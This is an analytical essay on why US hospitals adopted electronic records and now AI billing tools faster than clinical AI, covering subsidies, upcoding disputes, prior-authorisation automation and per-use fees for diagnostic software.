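Electronic health records are a closer parallel to AI in hospitals, because they are also expensive to install and change how clinicians work. In *Can Electronic Medical Record Systems Transform Health Care?* (2005), Hillestad, Bigelow and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, projected that the records could save the United States more than $81 billion a year. They had little direct evidence, so they extrapolated from the savings that early users had reported. They assumed that 90% of hospitals and doctors' offices would adopt the systems, that the systems would exchange data, and that providers would reorganise care around them.

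About $77 billion of the saving came from greater efficiency, mainly shorter hospital stays, less paperwork for nurses and better use of drugs. Most of the rest came from avoiding harmful drug reactions. *Health Information Technology*, a RAND summary from the same year, put the cost at about $8 billion a year over a 15-year adoption period. At the time, only 20–25% of hospitals had such a system.

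Hillestad (2008), in *The Potential Benefits and Costs of Increased Adoption of Health Information Technology*, told the US Senate's finance committee that adoption was slow mainly because hospitals and doctors had to buy the systems, while insurers and government programmes would receive most of the savings and patients would receive the better health. In his team's simulation, better management of four chronic illnesses, including diabetes and asthma, avoided 20 million days in hospital, 5 million emergency visits and 9 million office visits a year. Those reductions would save payers money and cut providers' income.

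RAND's account therefore combines dilution with displaced income, and it probably overstates the displaced income because its summary counts every shorter stay as lost revenue. Medicare pays most hospitals a fixed amount per admission, so those hospitals gain when a Medicare patient goes home early. Hospitals would also keep the savings on nurses' paperwork.

Girosi, Meili and Scoville (2005), in *Extrapolating Evidence of Health Information Technology Savings and Costs*, part of the same RAND project, calculated that savings would be five times costs over the adoption period. At that ratio, a provider that lost no income would break even by keeping a fifth of the savings. If the split explains why most hospitals had not bought the technology, they must have expected to keep a smaller share than that or to lose a lot of income. Alternatively, the savings may have been smaller than RAND estimated.

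RAND's own reassessment supports the last of these. When Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones revisited the projection in January 2013, annual US health spending had risen by about $800 billion. Nextgov's *Where are the electronic health record savings?* reports that they concluded the promised savings had not appeared. They blamed slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange data, and providers who had not reorganised their work. Health Imaging noted that the earlier study's funders included Cerner, which sold such systems, and GE Healthcare.

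A shortfall in 2013 does not refute the projection, because RAND expected low net savings early in a 15-year transition. But it suggests that doubt about the savings may help explain the slow start. A hospital manager who declined to buy in 2005 for that reason would have been partly right. When a projection assumes changes in working practice that buyers have not made, slow adoption despite a large projected gain is weak evidence of split incentives.

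The split may also have made the savings smaller. Hillestad noted that providers had little financial reason to share patient data with one another or to pay for the networks that would carry it. Avoiding duplicate tests depends partly on that sharing, so much of the gain could have been missed even if every hospital had bought a record system. Kellermann and Jones likewise wanted new payment models that reward the value of care rather than its volume.

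### What the HITECH subsidies changed

In February 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which offered up to $27 billion for adopting electronic records and using them in ways the government considered meaningful. Much of the money came from Medicare, one of the payers that stood to save. This was close to the side payment in Coase's argument, except that the government arranged it by law instead of leaving the parties to bargain.

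The formula for each hospital's payment started at $2 million and added $200 for each patient discharged above 1,150 a year, up to a ceiling. Medicare paid a fraction of that sum equal to its share of the hospital's patient days. Medicaid did the same for hospitals where it covered more than a tenth of patients. Payments continued for several years and totaled about two and a half times the first payment. Hospitals that still fell short after 2015 faced lower Medicare payments.

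*HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compared 4,268 hospitals eligible for the act's incentive payments with 851 ineligible ones, mainly psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals. The share of eligible hospitals with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year in 2008–2010 and by 14.2 points a year in 2011–2015. Among ineligible hospitals, yearly growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points.

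The difference-in-differences comparison uses the ineligible hospitals to estimate what would have happened without HITECH. Annual growth rose by 11 points among eligible hospitals and by 3.2 points among the others, so the estimated effect of HITECH is 7.8 points a year.

*Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (Dranove, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2014) compared hospitals that could all receive the subsidy, though some could expect far more than others, depending on their size and their share of Medicare and Medicaid patients. If the money mattered, adoption should have sped up more after 2008 at hospitals with larger payments relative to their operating costs. The study included only independent hospitals, because a parent company may make the adoption decision for the hospitals it owns.

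The link between a hospital's future payment and its rate of adoption was stable before 2009 and strengthened in 2009 and 2010, which suggests that the subsidy caused the change. A payment worth 1% of a hospital's yearly operating costs raised its chance of adopting in a given year by about 12%. For the average hospital, the full subsidy raised that chance by about 70% from a base of 9.6% a year. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with a rise as small as 22%.

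Adoption among these hospitals rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011. Dranove and colleagues estimated that without the subsidy it would have reached 67% in 2011. Extending that path along a logistic curve, they projected that it would have reached 77% in 2013. On this estimate, HITECH brought adoption forward by two years.

The subsidy was expensive because the government paid every hospital that qualified. Of every 100 independent hospitals, 77 had adopted by 2011 and received an average of $6.2 million each, about $480 million in total. Only ten of the 77 had adopted because of the subsidy, so it cost $48 million per additional adopter. About 87% of the money went to hospitals that would have bought a system by then anyway. Dranove and colleagues considered it politically impractical to pay only the hesitant hospitals, since that would have penalised early adopters.

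### Why the two evaluations differ

The two studies' headline numbers differ partly because the studies defined adoption differently. In Dranove and colleagues' sample, 48% of hospitals already had a system in 2008. In Adler-Milstein and Jha's, adoption among eligible hospitals rose 14.2 points a year for five years, or 71 points, so fewer than 30% can have had a system in 2010. Adler-Milstein and Jha must have used a stricter definition than Dranove and colleagues, who counted a hospital as soon as it had either of two advanced applications. A subsidy that rewards meaningful use may do more to extend a system's functions than to prompt a first purchase, and a stricter definition would capture that effect.

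The studies also dated the start of the programme differently. Dranove and colleagues counted 2009 and 2010 as years under HITECH, because hospitals could prepare for payments they knew were coming. Adler-Milstein and Jha counted them mostly as years before the programme, because payments began in 2011. Their study ran to 2015, whereas Dranove and colleagues stopped in 2011 and had to extrapolate.

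Both comparisons are biased, probably in opposite directions. Psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals were barely adopting electronic health records before 2011, so they were on the flat early part of the S-shaped curve. General hospitals were further along, and their adoption would probably have sped up without any subsidy. Using the first group to predict what general hospitals would have done without HITECH therefore gives the law too much credit.

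Dranove and colleagues could detect only effects that grew with the size of a hospital's HITECH payment. HITECH may also have affected all hospitals equally, for example by signalling that paper records had no future or by encouraging suppliers to expand. Their method would treat any resulting adoption as something that would have happened without HITECH, and so would underestimate the program's effect.

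If eligible hospitals had sped up only as much as ineligible ones, they would have gained 6.4 points a year after 2010. At that rate, the 71 points they gained in five years would have taken about 11 years, which implies that HITECH brought adoption forward by six years instead of two. Six is probably too many, because the calculation assumes steady growth over a period when adoption normally grows fastest. Two may be too few for the stricter kind of system, but it is the better-supported figure for a first purchase by an independent hospital.

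### How much of the delay did the subsidy remove?

A subsidy that speeds adoption by two years may not have removed the whole delay that a split caused. HITECH covered only part of the cost. According to Dranove and colleagues, the average hospital without a system in 2008 could expect about $5.3 million in total, while an average-sized hospital would pay at least $10 million to install and run one. HITECH also did not end fee-for-service payment, so the problem of displaced income remained. In 2011, 23% of the independent hospitals still had not adopted a system.

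The delay formula gives a rough estimate of how much delay from split incentives may have remained despite the subsidy. A subsidy of $5.3 million on a $10 million system lowers the buyer's cost to $4.7 million. If that brought adoption forward by two years, the ratio of gain to cost must have been growing at a rate of ln(10/4.7)/2, or about 0.38 a year. At that rate, a hospital that kept half the gain would have adopted 1.8 years later than one that kept all of it, and a hospital that kept a quarter, 3.7 years later.

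Those figures depend heavily on the price. If the system cost $20 million, the same subsidy was a smaller discount, and a two-year effect implies conditions were improving more slowly, at about 0.15 a year. The delays become 4.5 years for a hospital that kept half the gain and nine years for one that kept a quarter. None of these studies measured the share of the gain that hospitals kept, so we can't tell from this calculation which case is closest.

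It also assumes that hospitals were waiting because of a split, which the subsidy studies do not establish. Paying people to buy something expensive makes them buy it sooner whatever was holding them back. Dranove and colleagues suggest that the subsidy may instead have paid for two more years of use at hospitals that were unsure the systems were worth having. Hospitals may also have been short of money. In earlier work, Dranove and two colleagues found that hospitals that lost money in the 2008 stock market crash postponed buying electronic records. Even a hospital that expected to keep all the savings could have waited for that reason.

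## Why do American hospitals adopt billing AI faster than clinical AI?

Electronic records helped hospitals bill more fully and were also expected to keep patients out of the hospital, so it is hard to tell which benefit led hospitals to buy them. AI companies now sell the two benefits as separate products, which makes it easier to see which one hospitals pay for.

Suppose a medical practice handles 10,000 visits a year at $100 each and can buy either of two AI tools for $60,000 a year. The first adjusts patients' medication between appointments, which avoids 1,500 visits a year. The second writes fuller notes on each visit, which raises the average bill from $100 to $108. The table shows the yearly change in cash, assuming that the practice's other costs stay the same and that any freed appointments it refills also earn $100.

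| Invented example | Practice's fees | Price of the tool | Practice's result | All insurers' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit-avoiding tool, no appointments refilled | −$150,000 | −$60,000 | −$210,000 | +$150,000 |
| Visit-avoiding tool, half refilled | −$75,000 | −$60,000 | −$135,000 | +$75,000 |
| Visit-avoiding tool, all refilled | $0 | −$60,000 | −$60,000 | $0 |
| Note-writing assistant | +$80,000 | −$60,000 | +$20,000 | −$80,000 |

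The visit-avoiding tool loses money for the practice even if new patients fill every freed appointment, because revenue only returns to its earlier level and the practice has also paid for the software. The tool would break even only if the refilled visits earned $140 each. The note-writing assistant breaks even once it adds $6 to the average bill.

In every row, the practice and the insurers together lose $60,000, the price of the tool, because fees only move money between them. The first tool frees the clinician time that 1,500 visits would have taken and saves patients 1,500 trips. The practice can earn money from that time only by using it for other paid work.

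An insurer that saved $150,000 could offer to share the savings with the practice. If the practice refilled none of the appointments, it would need at least $210,000, so there would be no deal. If it refilled more than 600 of them with other insurers' patients, it would need less than $150,000, and a deal could benefit both sides. Bargaining therefore works best where practices have waiting lists.

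### What have hospitals bought?

PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) cites a survey in which every large health system reported adopting AI for clinical documentation. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin et al., 2026) cites a lower figure, apparently from the same survey. Of 43 non-profit respondents in autumn 2024, 60% were testing or had fully deployed ambient scribes, which listen to a visit and write the note. PHTI's figure probably includes systems that had only begun to plan. The share testing or using autonomous coding, in which software turns the medical record into billing codes, was 45%.

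Sellers advertise the financial return. Wennberg and colleagues quote one scribe company that promises an extra $13,000 per clinician a year, and a coding company that promises five dollars back for every dollar spent from the first day, with no change to how staff work. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and the "coding arms race", reports that the sales pitch has shifted from relieving burnout to raising revenue. One reason is that the physicians' network Doximity has released a free scribe, so a company that charges for transcription now has to offer something more, and better-paid codes are an obvious choice.

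Hospitals also buy clinical AI, such as software that warns when an inpatient is deteriorating. This fits the same incentives, because a hospital paid a fixed sum per admission keeps what it saves by preventing a complication. Hospitals are slower to adopt AI that would replace visits, procedures or other work they bill for.

An October report by PHTI concluded that the AI uses that fit fee-for-service payment had spread fastest and that most of them were administrative (Owens, 2026, *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care*). PHTI relies on workshops, and a survey that measured billing tools and visit-replacing tools on the same scale would be a better test.

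### How much time do scribes save?

A *JAMA* study (Rotenstein, 2026) compared clinicians who adopted a scribe with clinicians who did not. It covered 8,581 outpatient clinicians at five academic health systems, including 1,809 adopters, who used products from three vendors (Pennic, 2026). For every eight hours of scheduled patients, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on notes and 13.4 fewer minutes in the electronic record overall. They also saw 0.49 more patients a week.

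At that rate, a clinician with a full schedule would save about 80 minutes a week on notes, far more than half a visit takes, so little of the saved time became billable work. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that adopters and non-adopters spent similar amounts of time in the record outside working hours, so the saved time did not clearly become free time either. Clinicians who used the scribe for more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time, but only 32% of users used it that often.

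Smaller studies without a comparison group tend to show larger benefits. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening*, a review, includes a study of 12 dermatologists whose daily documentation time fell by 22%. It also includes a group of 3,442 physicians in which time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes for scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 for non-users in the same setting, so most of the users' improvement would probably have happened without the scribe.

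Time savings may be larger in emergency departments. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that physicians spent 28% less time on documentation per patient when they used a scribe, a saving of 72.6 seconds. That would be about 24 minutes in a shift with 20 patients. But physicians chose when to use the tool and may have picked encounters that suited it. The statistical adjustment for patients' condition only partly corrects for this.

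PHTI gives a much lower figure of about two hours per physician a year, based on an account of 2.5 million uses over one year. The *JAMA* estimate would come to more than 50 hours for a physician with 1,600 scheduled hours. Such averages depend heavily on how many of the counted physicians use the tool regularly.

The evidence that clinicians like scribes is firmer. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, another review, reports a randomised trial of two scribe products. Both improved clinicians' scores on a well-being questionnaire, and one also made their work feel less demanding. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, attributes the rapid uptake of scribes largely to clinicians who wanted relief from paperwork. A hospital might therefore buy a scribe to keep its doctors, even if doing so didn't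 increase billing.

### How do scribes change what hospitals bill?

American doctors bill an office visit at one of several levels, and levels 4 and 5 pay the most. The level depends on how complex or long the visit was, and the doctor's note has to support it. Advisory Board (2026), a health-care research firm, describes how an AI scribe can raise revenue. Its fuller notes may show that a visit qualified for level 4 or 5, it may suggest codes the doctor would have left out, and doctors who finish their notes sooner may see more patients.

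*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, who adopted AI scribes with those who did not. It measured productivity in relative value units (RVUs), the points Medicare uses to price a doctor's work. Adopters gained 1.81 RVUs a week, worth $3,044 a year per physician at Medicare's 2025 rates, according to TechTarget. They also handled 0.80 more encounters a week, a rise of 2.8%, and insurers did not deny a larger proportion of their claims.

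Holmgren cautioned in UCSF's announcement that the study could not show how much of the gain came from extra care rather than different coding. The adopters were volunteers at a single health system, and early volunteers may have been the physicians who stood to benefit most.

| Source of the estimate | What it counts | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|---|
| Five-system study, from Mass General Brigham | Revenue from extra visits | About $2,000 |
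| Holmgren and colleagues | All RVUs, at Medicare rates | $3,044 |
| PHTI, from a validation report on the scribe company Suki | One health system's billing, with more level 4 and 5 visits | About $12,000 |
| Wennberg and colleagues, quoting a vendor | The vendor's advertised gain | $13,000 |

The academic estimates are a quarter or less of the vendors' figures. Part of the gap reflects real revenue, because private insurers usually pay more than Medicare and the five-system estimate leaves out gains from higher coding. But vendors also choose which customers to publicise. At the lowest estimate, a scribe pays for itself only if its subscription costs not much more than $2,000 a year.

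Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* used insurance claims to track six large health systems that had installed AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, these systems billed a larger share of visits at better-paid levels, for both new and established patients, though the size of the shift varied. Part of that shift must have another cause, since PHTI notes that complex office visits had been growing as a share of the total for a decade.

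The two sides publicly disagree about how AI scribes affect bills. But Caroline Pearson, who runs PHTI, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers all said in private that it was "quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity."

### The insurers' case

A hospital usually receives a set payment for each type of inpatient admission, and many types have a higher payment for patients with secondary diagnoses, such as complications or other illnesses. Software that searches the record for a missed diagnosis can therefore raise the payment without any change in treatment.

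Wennberg and colleagues at Blue Health Intelligence, a data company that serves the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, looked for this pattern in claims from April 2022 to March 2025. The claims came from plans with about 62 million members. The tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth raised the share of admissions coded as complex from 46.8% to 59.8%. At the other hospitals, the share rose from 51.2% to 55.4%.

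Doctors often treat anaemia after childbirth with a blood transfusion, so transfusion rates help show whether treatment changed along with diagnosis. In the hospitals where the diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity admissions, while transfusions rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years, and found that fewer than a fifth of the audited cases met the clinical criteria for anaemia.

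The audit is the best evidence of wrong coding, but the insurer picked an extreme case. The wider comparison also has weaknesses. Transfusions did rise by half in the fast-growing hospitals, though from a very low base, and a count of transfusions misses milder anaemia, which doctors treat with iron. Those hospitals also started with half the diagnosis rate of the others, which suggests that some had been missing real cases. But catching up does not easily explain why they then overtook the rest.

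From this and related work, the Blue Cross researchers estimated that AI-backed coding had added $663 million to inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion to outpatient spending, according to HFMA (2026), a body for health-care finance staff. The weakest part of the estimate is its attribution to AI. Digital Health Insights notes that the research did not identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals had used. Wennberg and colleagues themselves cite government and academic studies that found the same upward drift in the 2010s, when people still coded by hand.

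According to a second Blue Cross analysis, from September 2026, hospitals billed 37% of inpatient stays as medically complex in early 2023 and 40% by late 2025 (Wilkins, 2026, *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices*). The increase cost the Blue Cross companies $942 million over 2024 and 2025, including $653 million from secondary diagnoses (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Among patients having major bowel surgery, for example, diagnoses of a partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33%, but the insurers found no matching rise in treatment.

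These companies cover more than 100 million people, so the extra cost is less than $5 per person a year. That is small compared with an American insurance premium, but the analysis covered only inpatients. Wennberg and colleagues give a larger estimate for 2023 to 2024, when inpatient costs per member rose by about 9%. They attribute a fifth of that rise to coding.

### The hospitals' and billing companies' reply

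*Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that the companies selling the tools say their tools correct years of under-documentation and that the fault lies with the billing system. Trilliant's researchers lean the same way. One of them argues in TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* that doctors had been billing too low, partly because their notes were incomplete and partly because they feared breaking the False Claims Act, which penalises overcharging the government. An AI scribe records how long a visit took and what it covered, so the doctor can safely bill at the higher level.

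The American Hospital Association (AHA) adds that patients are sicker. Its August *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the standard index of how ill hospital patients are, and attributes it to an ageing population and the move of simpler cases to outpatient clinics. But that index is calculated from the same diagnosis codes that are in dispute, so it cannot settle whether patients are sicker. Ageing is also a poor explanation for a jump at one hospital system but not its neighbours, because it happens slowly and everywhere.

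AHA's charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss. Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans receive more public money when their members have more diagnoses. AHA cites an estimate by Congress's Medicare advisers that insurers' own upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments in 2025. These insurers, like hospitals, therefore have a reason to buy software that finds more diagnoses.

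Razia Hashmi, a vice president at the Blue Cross association, said there "may be an element of correct coding" but thought upcoding was more likely (Muoio, 2026). The distinction matters much less for adoption than for whether insurers should pay, because a hospital earns the extra money whether the software finds real illnesses or doubtful ones. PHTI warns that even accurate coding would raise spending if prices stay the same. Mehmet Oz, who heads the federal agency that runs Medicare, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing and raise costs in the short term, though he expects savings later (Hughes, 2026).

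### Why the insurers' response can speed adoption

Some insurers have begun to downcode claims, paying them at a lower level than the provider billed. PHTI reports that some use algorithms to find doctors who bill high levels unusually often and automatically cut their payments. Others have paused or withdrawn such policies after doctors and state regulators protested. In 2026 legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills to restrict the practice.

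Suppose the insurer in the invented example responds to the note-writing assistant by cutting $8 from every visit, whoever wrote the note. A practice with the assistant again earns $100 a visit but still pays $60,000 for the software. A practice without it earns $92 a visit and loses $80,000. The practice should still buy the assistant to limit its losses, although both the practice and the insurer would have been as well off or better off if nobody had bought it.

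Real cuts are more selective than this, but PHTI fears they could have the same effect on providers that have not bought the tools. Government data suggest that these providers are more often small, rural or independent, so a policy aimed at larger systems could reduce their income.

### Prior authorisation

Many insurers require prior authorisation, their advance approval for a treatment, drug or scan. PHTI estimates that each round of a request costs the provider $20–30 and the insurer $40–50. Insurers accept that expense because the process may cut medical and drug spending by as much as 5%.

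Providers now use AI to fill in forms, draft medical justifications and write appeals, while insurers use it to sort requests and support their decisions. Each side keeps what it saves on labour, so neither has a reason to wait, but each also creates work for the other.

In a hypothetical case, a doctor's office has a one-in-ten chance of winning a $200 appeal, so the appeal is worth $20 on average. If staff time costs $25, the office doesn't appeal. If software cuts the cost to $5, it does, and the insurer has to review a case it would otherwise never have seen. Insurers make the same calculation. If requiring approval for a type of scan saves an insurer an average of $20 per request, the requirement isn't worthwhile when each review costs $45, but it is when each costs $10.

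The number of appeals could grow a lot. Insurers initially refuse about one request in ten. In Medicare Advantage, patients and providers appeal only 12% of refusals and win 82% of those appeals. They presumably pick the strongest cases, so further appeals would succeed less often, but many would still be worth sending at a few dollars each.

Several participants in PHTI's workshop had seen "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiplied the messages about a single request. One provider complained that "bots don't get tired of asking questions" and that the queue for human review kept growing. PHTI found no evidence that AI had lowered the average cost of a request after including the cost of the software. Nobody has published a count of messages before and after automation, so the scale of the increase is unknown.

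The same contest takes place over bills after treatment. In Becker's *Where payers stand in the 'AI arms race' with providers*, one executive described cutting initial denials from 15% to less than 2%, and called the effort unsustainable for both sides. Patients have sued over insurers' use of algorithms to deny claims, arguing that nobody assessed their cases individually, and the courts have yet to decide (KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*).

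Companies still forecast large savings. UnitedHealth, the biggest American health insurer, expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital chain HCA expects about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*. Adding the two figures could overstate the gain to the health system, because some of one company's savings may be the other's extra cost.

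AI could also remove rounds of the process instead of speeding them up. Optum, a sister company of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, tested a system for drug approvals with the Cleveland Clinic and reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information. PHTI cautions that such pilots are narrow and that the companies report their own results. Insurers also disagree about which procedures need approval. Four large insurers together require it for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of those codes. A federal rule will require many plans to exchange requests electronically from January 2027, but it does not change each plan's medical criteria.

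### Why fee-for-service misfits clinical AI

PHTI's April report covers administrative AI, where payment rules encourage too much activity. Its July report, based on the May workshop, explains why the same rules discourage clinical AI, using the example of high blood pressure. Fewer than one in four American adults with the condition have it under control, although effective drugs exist and patients can measure their blood pressure at home with a cuff.

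Without AI, the patient brings readings to an appointment and the clinician adjusts the drugs. Fee-for-service suits this arrangement because payment roughly matches the work. With assistive AI, software monitors the readings between visits and drafts changes for the clinician to approve. PHTI considers fee-for-service a partial fit for assistive AI. Medicare could adapt the codes that already pay clinicians for supervising others' work, but a clinician would still have to approve every change.

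When autonomous AI changes the dose itself, the appointments that providers bill for largely disappear. A new fee for each automated adjustment would create the opposite problem if it were set with human labour in mind. An extra adjustment costs little more than the computing, so the fee would reward providers for running the software as often as possible. A much lower fee would remove that incentive, but workshop participants expected providers to respond by avoiding the tools or using them only for patients on whom they made money. Payment for results, which Medicare is testing in a programme called ACCESS, is one attempt to avoid both outcomes.

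Mass General Brigham, a large non-profit health system in Massachusetts, struggled to expand a programme in which patients measured their blood pressure at home. An algorithm set out the treatment steps, and staff without clinical licences guided patients through them under pharmacists' supervision. PHTI considers the results promising and sees room to automate more of the work. The obstacles to expansion included the investment needed and the lack of a lasting way to get paid for the programme.

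Mass General Brigham was also one of the five systems in the *JAMA* study of scribes, so the same organisation adopted a commercial note-writing tool but could not scale a blood-pressure treatment programme that replaced visits. This matches the prediction from the invented example, but it is only one case, and the two products differ in more than their effect on income. A scribe fits into an ordinary appointment, while the blood-pressure programme needed new staff roles, home monitors and a different way of treating patients, all of which would be expensive under any payment system.

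### Regulation and ease of use

PHTI's October report, *Driving Adoption of High-Value AI in Healthcare*, lists obstacles to clinical AI besides payment, including unsettled liability, rules on what work a machine may do, and a lack of agreed evidence standards.

Pearson told Owens that administrative uses "are not regulated, and they can make money for the entities that adopt them." Billing tools have both advantages. A tool that drafts a note also carries less risk than one that changes a prescription, because a clinician reads the note before signing it. A split incentive would lead hospitals to adopt billing AI faster, but they would probably do so even if clinical AI paid equally well.

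Hospitals that earn money from keeping patients well are a cleaner comparison because they have the same regulators as other hospitals but different incentives. However, the ACOs in the opioid-treatment survey were also slow to adopt.

### The 2027 Medicaid cuts

The budget law that Congress passed in July 2025 cuts federal spending on Medicaid. From January 2027, states that expanded the programme must generally require many adults to document work or similar activity to keep their coverage. Limits on some of the ways states fund hospital payments begin to tighten in 2028. Hospitals will treat more patients who cannot pay, and the hospitals that serve the poorest areas will lose the most.

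A hospital short of cash wants a larger and quicker return. In the invented example, the note-writing assistant costs $60,000 and brings in $80,000, or $1.33 for each dollar spent. If the practice starts requiring $1.50, it will reject the assistant unless the assistant adds $9 to each bill instead of $8. So the cuts could slow purchases of billing AI as well, especially if the modest gains in the academic studies are more accurate than the vendors' figures. Coding software that really returned $5 for each dollar would still easily meet the higher requirement.

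A stricter financial test rules out more clinical tools than billing tools, because the savings from clinical tools come later and go partly to others. Hospitals may postpone clinical tools, as some postponed electronic records after the 2008 crash.

When a hospital admits an uninsured patient who cannot pay, it bears the cost of care and receives little or nothing. A tool that keeps such a patient well saves the hospital money without reducing its income. Losing Medicaid revenue thus gives hospitals a stronger reason to prevent some admissions but leaves them less money to do so.

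## Does paying for AI directly speed its use, and at what cost?

An insurer that wants hospitals to use clinical AI can pay them a fee for each use. The HITECH payments for electronic records ended after a few years, but per-use fees continue for as long as the hospital runs the software, and the total grows with the number of patients. Medicare has paid this way for one kind of diagnostic software since 2001, long enough to assess the effects.

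### Mammography software

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram so that the radiologist looks at them again. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first product in 1998, and in 2001 Medicare began paying extra for each mammogram read with the software. Fenton, Xing and colleagues (2013), in *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection*, found that use of the software among older women on Medicare rose from 3.6% of screening mammograms in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006. Rao, Levin and colleagues (2010) put the figure for 2008 at 74%. The fee was probably not the only cause, because clinics were also replacing film with digital images, which made the software easier to run.

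Accuracy did not improve. In 2007, Fenton and other colleagues compared 43 American clinics, seven of which started using the software during the study. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) covered about 626,000 digital mammograms. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both with and without the software. Those who read some mammograms with it and some without missed more cancers when they used it. The best result in its favour came from the Medicare study, in which invasive cancers were somewhat more likely to be caught at an early stage if the radiologist had used the software.

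Lehman and colleagues reported that the United States was spending more than $400 million a year on computer-aided detection software for mammograms. By 2018, new billing codes had included its fee in the price of the mammogram, so clinics no longer earned more by using the software.

Medicare's payment method also shaped what clinics used the software for. In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram. In a British trial of 31,057 women, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) found that one reader with the software caught 198 of 227 cancers and two readers without it caught 199, although the single reader called back slightly more women for further tests. Replacing the second reader with software could therefore have saved a scarce specialist's time. American clinics mostly had one reader already, and the fee paid them to add software to that reader's work, which saved no labour.

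Newer software is better. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) found that AI-supported reading of mammograms caught at least as many cancers as two human readers, with 44% less reading work. A fee for such a tool might buy something useful. But Medicare's 2001 fee did not depend on whether the older software worked in ordinary clinics, and most clinics were using it by the time researchers found out.

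### Retinal screening

A second fee had a much weaker effect. Diabetes can damage the retina before a patient notices anything, and many patients miss their regular eye examinations. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first medical software to make a diagnosis without a doctor interpreting the image. Staff at a primary-care practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports whether the patient needs to see a specialist. In the 900-patient trial that led to approval, it detected 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91% of the rest.

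Autonomous retinal screening has had its own billing code since January 2021, and Medicare set a national price of about $45 from 2022. Payment should work well here because the practice that buys the software does not earn money from eye examinations, so it loses no income by automating them. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Increases Screening and Follow-Up for Diabetic Retinopathy in Youth*, randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of the referral group.

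Yet Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, counted only 15,097 claims for retinal AI up to June 2023. Their database does not include every American claim, but even if it held only one in ten, the true number would be about 60,000 examinations a year, or one for every 500 Americans with diagnosed diabetes. The count stops two and a half years after the billing code appeared, so it misses any later growth.

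Software that estimates blood flow in the coronary arteries from a CT scan has had 67,306 claims since 2018. That is about twice as many per year of availability as the retinal software, from a far smaller group of eligible patients. Medicare paid hospitals roughly $1,000 for each analysis, over 20 times the $45 retinal fee. The two products differ in many ways besides price, so the comparison proves little by itself, but it is consistent with $45 being too little to speed adoption.

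Suppose a practice spends $20,000 a year on a camera, a software licence and staff training, plus $5 of staff time on each examination. At a fee of $45, it needs 500 examinations a year to break even, which a large clinic with many diabetic patients can manage but a small practice cannot. Wu and colleagues found that medical AI was more common in richer, urban areas and in places with an academic hospital. One would expect to find large clinics there, but also people who are enthusiastic about AI.

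A fee per use favours tools that fit easily into existing work, regardless of how much they help patients. The mammography fee paid for a tool that a busy clinic could add to every scan with almost no trouble, and it spread fast. The tool covered by the retinal fee was more useful, but it needed new equipment and a new routine, and it spread slowly.

### Why most AI tools have no fee of their own

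Hall (2026) says in *The Reading Room Podcast* that the FDA has cleared hundreds of radiology algorithms, but only a few have Category I codes, the permanent billing codes that most insurers recognise. One reason is that Medicare often believes it is already paying for the work. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Why CMS Won't Pay for AI Lung Nodule Detection on CT* (2026), the radiologist Lauren Nicola explains that existing codes may already cover the detection of lung nodules. If they do, a separate fee for software that detects them alongside a radiologist would pay for the same work twice, as the mammography fee arguably did.

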